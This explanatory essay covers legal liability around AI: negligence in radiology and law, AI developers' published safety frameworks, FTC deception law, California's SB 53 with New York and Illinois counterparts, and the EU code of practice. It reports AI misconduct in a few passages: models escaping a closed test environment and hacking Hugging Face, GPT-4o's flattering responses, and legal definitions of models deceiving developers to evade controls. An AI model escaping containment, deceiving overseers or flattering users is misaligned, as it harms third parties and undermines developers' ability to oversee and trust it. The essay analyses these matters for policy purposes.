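If radiologists expect to be blamed for every warning they reject, they may start accepting false alarms to protect themselves. If half of a tool's warnings are wrong, that would mean one needless follow-up scan for every real finding.

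### When not using AI could be a failing

So far, professionals have got into trouble for using AI badly or ignoring it. A patient might one day argue that a hospital was negligent for having no AI at all, much as Judge Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper* that the tugs should have had radios.

Breast screening is a plausible place for such a claim because there is evidence that AI can find more cancers and save work. A Swedish trial with about 106,000 women compared standard reading by two radiologists with a system in which AI decided how many radiologists should read each scan and marked suspicious areas. Screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Later results showed no increase in cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

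An English claim would probably still fail today. Under the *Bolam* test, the hospital could call radiologists who read scans competently without AI. *Bolitho* requires a logical basis for that practice, and they could give one, such as doubt about whether the Swedish results apply to their own patients and scanners. Official advice has also been cautious. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, said hospitals could use four AI products to help find fractures while researchers gathered more evidence, but it did not instruct hospitals to buy them.

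The defence will weaken as more hospitals adopt such tools and test them locally. The claim would then make more sense against the hospital than against the radiologist, who can't install software alone. A radiologist who switched off the hospital's proven tool because it was annoying would be much more exposed to a claim.

Lawyers may face the question sooner, over their bills. In *Cass v. 1410088 Ontario Inc.* (2018), a Canadian judge reduced the legal costs the losing side had to pay, saying that AI would have shortened the winning lawyers' preparation. In its 2024 guidance on generative AI, the American Bar Association accepts that lawyers may eventually need such tools to do some tasks competently. A client who paid for 40 hours of document review could then use that guidance to dispute the bill, but a lawyer who used AI would still have to check every case it cited.

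## AI developers' own policies and public commitments

Butler Snow's AI policy helped the firm escape sanction in Alabama, but the judge could have held the policy against the partners if they had ignored it themselves. Companies that develop large AI models take a bigger risk of this kind because they publish long documents about the tests they will run and the safeguards they will apply. A claimant or an attorney general can compare those documents with what the companies did.

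### Internal rules as evidence of negligence

Suppose the pipe firm's manual tells staff to run 50 known cracked welds through the classifier every week, while most competitors do this once a month. The staff skip three weeks, and then a cracked joint bursts and injures someone. The claimant's lawyer will ask for the manual early and will want the jury to hear that the firm broke its own rule.

American courts often let jurors consider a company's internal rule without treating a breach of it as proof of negligence. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), in which a federal court in Michigan treated a company's internal standards as relevant but not decisive. Internal documents can also affect arguments about which outside standards matter. In *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), the company's own documents referred to OSHA and ANSI standards. Hurwitz and Lu think such references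 can support an inference that a company considered those standards relevant, even if the parties dispute whether the standards formally applied. An AI developer whose planning documents cite NIST's framework would struggle to argue that the framework was irrelevant to its product.

The Supreme Court of Indiana limited the use of a business's own rules to define ordinary care in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's rules were evidence of the care Wal-Mart considered ordinary. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a business may set itself rules that go beyond ordinary care. It wanted businesses to be able to follow best practice without that practice becoming a legal minimum.

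The pipe firm could make the same argument, that a careful firm tests monthly and its weekly rule was an extra precaution. But if the firm wrote in its manual that it chose weekly tests because the classifier once got much worse within a fortnight, that explanation will hurt its case more than the rule does.

Claimants already quote AI companies' words against them. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites OpenAI's later admission that its model GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". It also cites a warning by OpenAI's safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Neither is a promise, but the complaint uses both to argue that OpenAI knew its product was dangerous. The warning is probably more useful for this, because an admission made afterwards doesn't show what the company knew at the time.

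### Promises that other people rely on

A promise can also create a new duty. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The US Supreme Court reasoned that the Coast Guard didn't have to provide a lighthouse, but once sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working or warn them that it had failed.

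Under the American doctrine of voluntary undertaking, someone who takes on a service that protects other people must perform it with reasonable care. They may be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the danger, or if people come to harm because they relied on the service.

Suppose the software company promises to test each new version of the weld classifier and to warn customers if it misses more cracks, so the pipe firm drops its own weekly check. If the software company then quietly stops testing and releases a worse version, an injured worker would have a good argument against the company, because the pipe firm relied on the promise and gave up a check that might have caught the problem.

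It is much harder to base a legal duty on a general policy. The farmers in the *Syngenta* litigation lost money when China rejected American corn containing a genetically modified strain that Syngenta had sold before China approved it. They relied on an industry policy, but the court refused to treat it as the source of a duty. The case continued, and later in 2017 a jury in Kansas awarded farmers nearly $218 million for negligence.

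In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii asks for a pause on OpenAI's products there until the company carries out safety measures that it has itself called necessary. One is a past commitment to devote 20% of its resources to alignment and safety research. OpenAI's announcement in July 2023 was narrower, because it promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. A plaintiff who called this an undertaking would have to identify someone who relied on it, and explain how more research would have prevented a particular injury. (The Hawaii claim also relies on other theories, including public nuisance.)

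### Deceptive statements about safety

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company can therefore break this law by making a false claim about a fairly safe product, even if no one is injured.

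In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The resulting order banned unsupported claims about accuracy but imposed no fine.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order that follows. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

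Specific public claims carry more risk of sanction than vague ones because they are easier to prove false. A developer's claim that it tests every model for dangerous behaviour before release can be checked against its test records, while "we take safety seriously" is hard to disprove. A promise about the future is harder to judge, because the company may have meant it and later changed its mind. But if the company drops the practice and leaves the promise on its website, customers are likely to think the practice continues.

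In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. The agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding of a violation. But the topics suggest that investigators may compare what the companies said about safety with what they did.

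States have their own versions of this law. The Florida Department of Legal Affairs has sued OpenAI under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It has asked the court to stop the alleged practices and to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The personal claim is unusual and could worry executives more than a fine on the company would, but Florida will have to prove what Altman knew and did.

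### The White House and Seoul commitments

Governments asked AI developers for voluntary commitments before any American state required developers to publish safety policies. In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). By the following summer, sixteen companies had made the commitments.

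At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the risks it considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those limits.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the sixteen companies on both sets of promises by comparing their public disclosures with a detailed list of criteria. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that a company disclosed no evidence that met the criteria. It doesn't prove that the company left its weights unprotected, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public.

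*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks published after the Seoul AI summit on 65 criteria from risk management in established safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score only 52%.

These later scores are lower, but they don't show that companies got worse at keeping promises. The White House study scored companies on whether they could show that they had done what they promised, so a company could score well by keeping a weak promise. The Seoul study instead scored how good the promised methods were.

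### What the three state laws require

California's legislature made such frameworks compulsory in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, noting that the major developers had already made them "an industry best practice". The law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

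These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A catastrophic risk is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. Another is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 does not require any particular standard, but if a developer's framework commits it to following ISO/IEC 42001, for example, departing from that standard could breach state law.

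With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, and their results. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which cover developers of the same size.

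| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish and follow a framework starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
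| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, which gives them slightly less room to be vague. It also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive reports. The office can make rules and consider requiring further disclosures.

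Most of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and its framework and audit duties follow a year later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which calls it the first state AI law to require independent auditors. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. In California, outsiders have to work out from published documents whether a developer followed its framework, unless an employee reports a breach under the law's whistleblower protections.

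An injured person cannot sue for a breach of the New York or Illinois law itself, and only California's attorney general can recover the fines under SB 53. But all three laws leave duties under other laws in place, so a claimant could still offer the framework as evidence of negligence.

Legislators reduced the fines before the laws took effect. California's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York also cut its maximums by nine-tenths: a first violation can now cost $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. Even for the smallest developers covered, with annual revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue.

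### The allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework more than once. The first accusation came in February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute.

OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to reach that level. According to the Midas Project, the company's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and OpenAI released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording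 was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's safety report.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI's defence also depends on indirect tests for long-range autonomy, and the company admitted that it had no definitive one.

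SB 53 may give a developer less protection for an honest mistake than OpenAI would like. The ban on misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A developer that sincerely misread its own rule might avoid liability for a misleading statement but still face a claim that it broke the framework, although a court would presumably consider good faith when setting the fine.

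The second accusation concerns OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, a document for regulators published in May 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that, under the framework, OpenAI will assess each new model for risks of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

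OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older document, its Preparedness Framework. It said a newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. If it did the assessments, it may still have failed to publish the summaries that SB 53 requires. If it never did them, it may have failed to follow its own framework. Either failure could lead to a fine, but never doing the assessments seems much worse.

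The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. A court could count three releases as three violations, with a maximum fine of $3 million, or count each missing tier separately, which would make twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. Under New York's penalty scale, the same counts would give maximums of $7 million and $34 million.

Neither accusation appears to have reached a court, and in February California's attorney general would not confirm or deny any investigation. California's interpretation of these duties will matter elsewhere, partly because New York and Illinois copied much of the wording. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) makes a similar point about the state's influence on AI governance in other states and abroad.

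### The Hugging Face incident

California's attorney general has opened an investigation into OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed testing environment and exploited security weaknesses to get onto the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. It says the inquiry covers incidents caused by the company and its models, so the state may not be relying on SB 53.

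Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this omission a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round its controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

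The gap is in what developers must report. They must follow their frameworks whether or not anyone has been hurt. If a developer promised secure test environments in its framework and did not provide them, the state could in principle sue over the broken promise, even though the developer did not have to report the escape to the state.

### The EU code of practice

The EU AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Since August 2025 the Act has required these providers to document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public.

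About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the code gives a company a clearer route to compliance, but not the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the code. A company that does not sign must show that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission suggests that it compare its own measures with those in the code and explain the differences, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. In practice, the code is therefore also a benchmark for non-signatories such as Meta, much as HSE's guidance is for a British factory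 that prefers its own method.

The code is stricter than SB 53 about what a framework must contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories with the most capable models must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their models have not yet reached. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

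The four risks in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are the four that the EU code requires signatories to assess. OpenAI seems to have written one document for both the EU and California. If so, California's attorney general may be able to enforce categories that OpenAI took from a voluntary European code. The missing tiers could then matter in Europe too, although signatories send their full safety reports to the AI Office, which may already have more information than the public.

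Fines under the EU Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Act requires the Commission to take commitments made under the code into account when it sets a fine. This should help a company that tried to keep its commitments and fell short, but it seems unlikely to help one that signed the code and then ignored it.

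The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Before it fines a provider, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow a reply. Four months of enforcement powers is too short to judge how firmly it will act, so the value of signing still depends mostly on what the Commission has said it will do.

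### Whether companies will promise less

If developers can be punished only for breaking their own commitments, their safest policy is to commit to very little. A developer's lawyers could change "we will test" to "we may test", or remove a threshold that the next model might cross. The Indiana court had a similar worry when it refused to let Wal-Mart's manual define ordinary care. Punishing careful companies for falling short of their own ambitious rules, while careless companies go unpunished, would discourage companies from setting high standards.

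The fines are probably too small to have much effect by themselves. If a developer thought it had a 10% chance of breaking a promise, its expected fine in California for a single violation would be at most $100,000. Investigations, bad publicity and private lawsuits could cost far more, and those risks existed before SB 53.

Developers were also weakening their commitments before these laws made them enforceable. In April 2025, five months before California's governor signed SB 53, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly. Competition can evidently lead developers to hedge their commitments even when they face no threat of a fine.

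The easiest way for a developer to promise less is to publish nothing, and compulsory publication rules that out. A developer in California has to say something about all ten subjects and publicly justify material changes. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law lets a company change its plan as needed, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. If OpenAI believed in February that its rule on safeguards was too broad, it could have rewritten the rule before releasing the model. Developers take less risk in making a promise they can revise, but such a promise is also less useful to the public.

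The weakness of SB 53 is that it doesn't stop a developer from being vague. A developer could write "we consider a range of thresholds and apply appropriate mitigations" in its framework, which might satisfy the law and would be almost impossible to break. The auditors in Illinois could have the same difficulty, since their main job is to check compliance and they could hardly report a breach of a plan that made no specific commitments.

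It would be better to set a minimum for what companies must promise, as the EU code does with its risk tiers and safety margins. New York's new office might also move toward one through its power to make rules. But engineers still disagree about how to measure many of these risks, so a regulator that set a minimum could make everyone adopt a poor test. Requiring each developer to state a measurable threshold and explain it would at least leave the choice of test open.

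OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025 but now wants the law to go further. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thinks the request may partly be meant to create obstacles for competitors. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the request a bad one. A company that has already made burdensome promises has good reason to want its competitors to make them too, and a common minimum would reduce the advantage a competitor gains by promising less.
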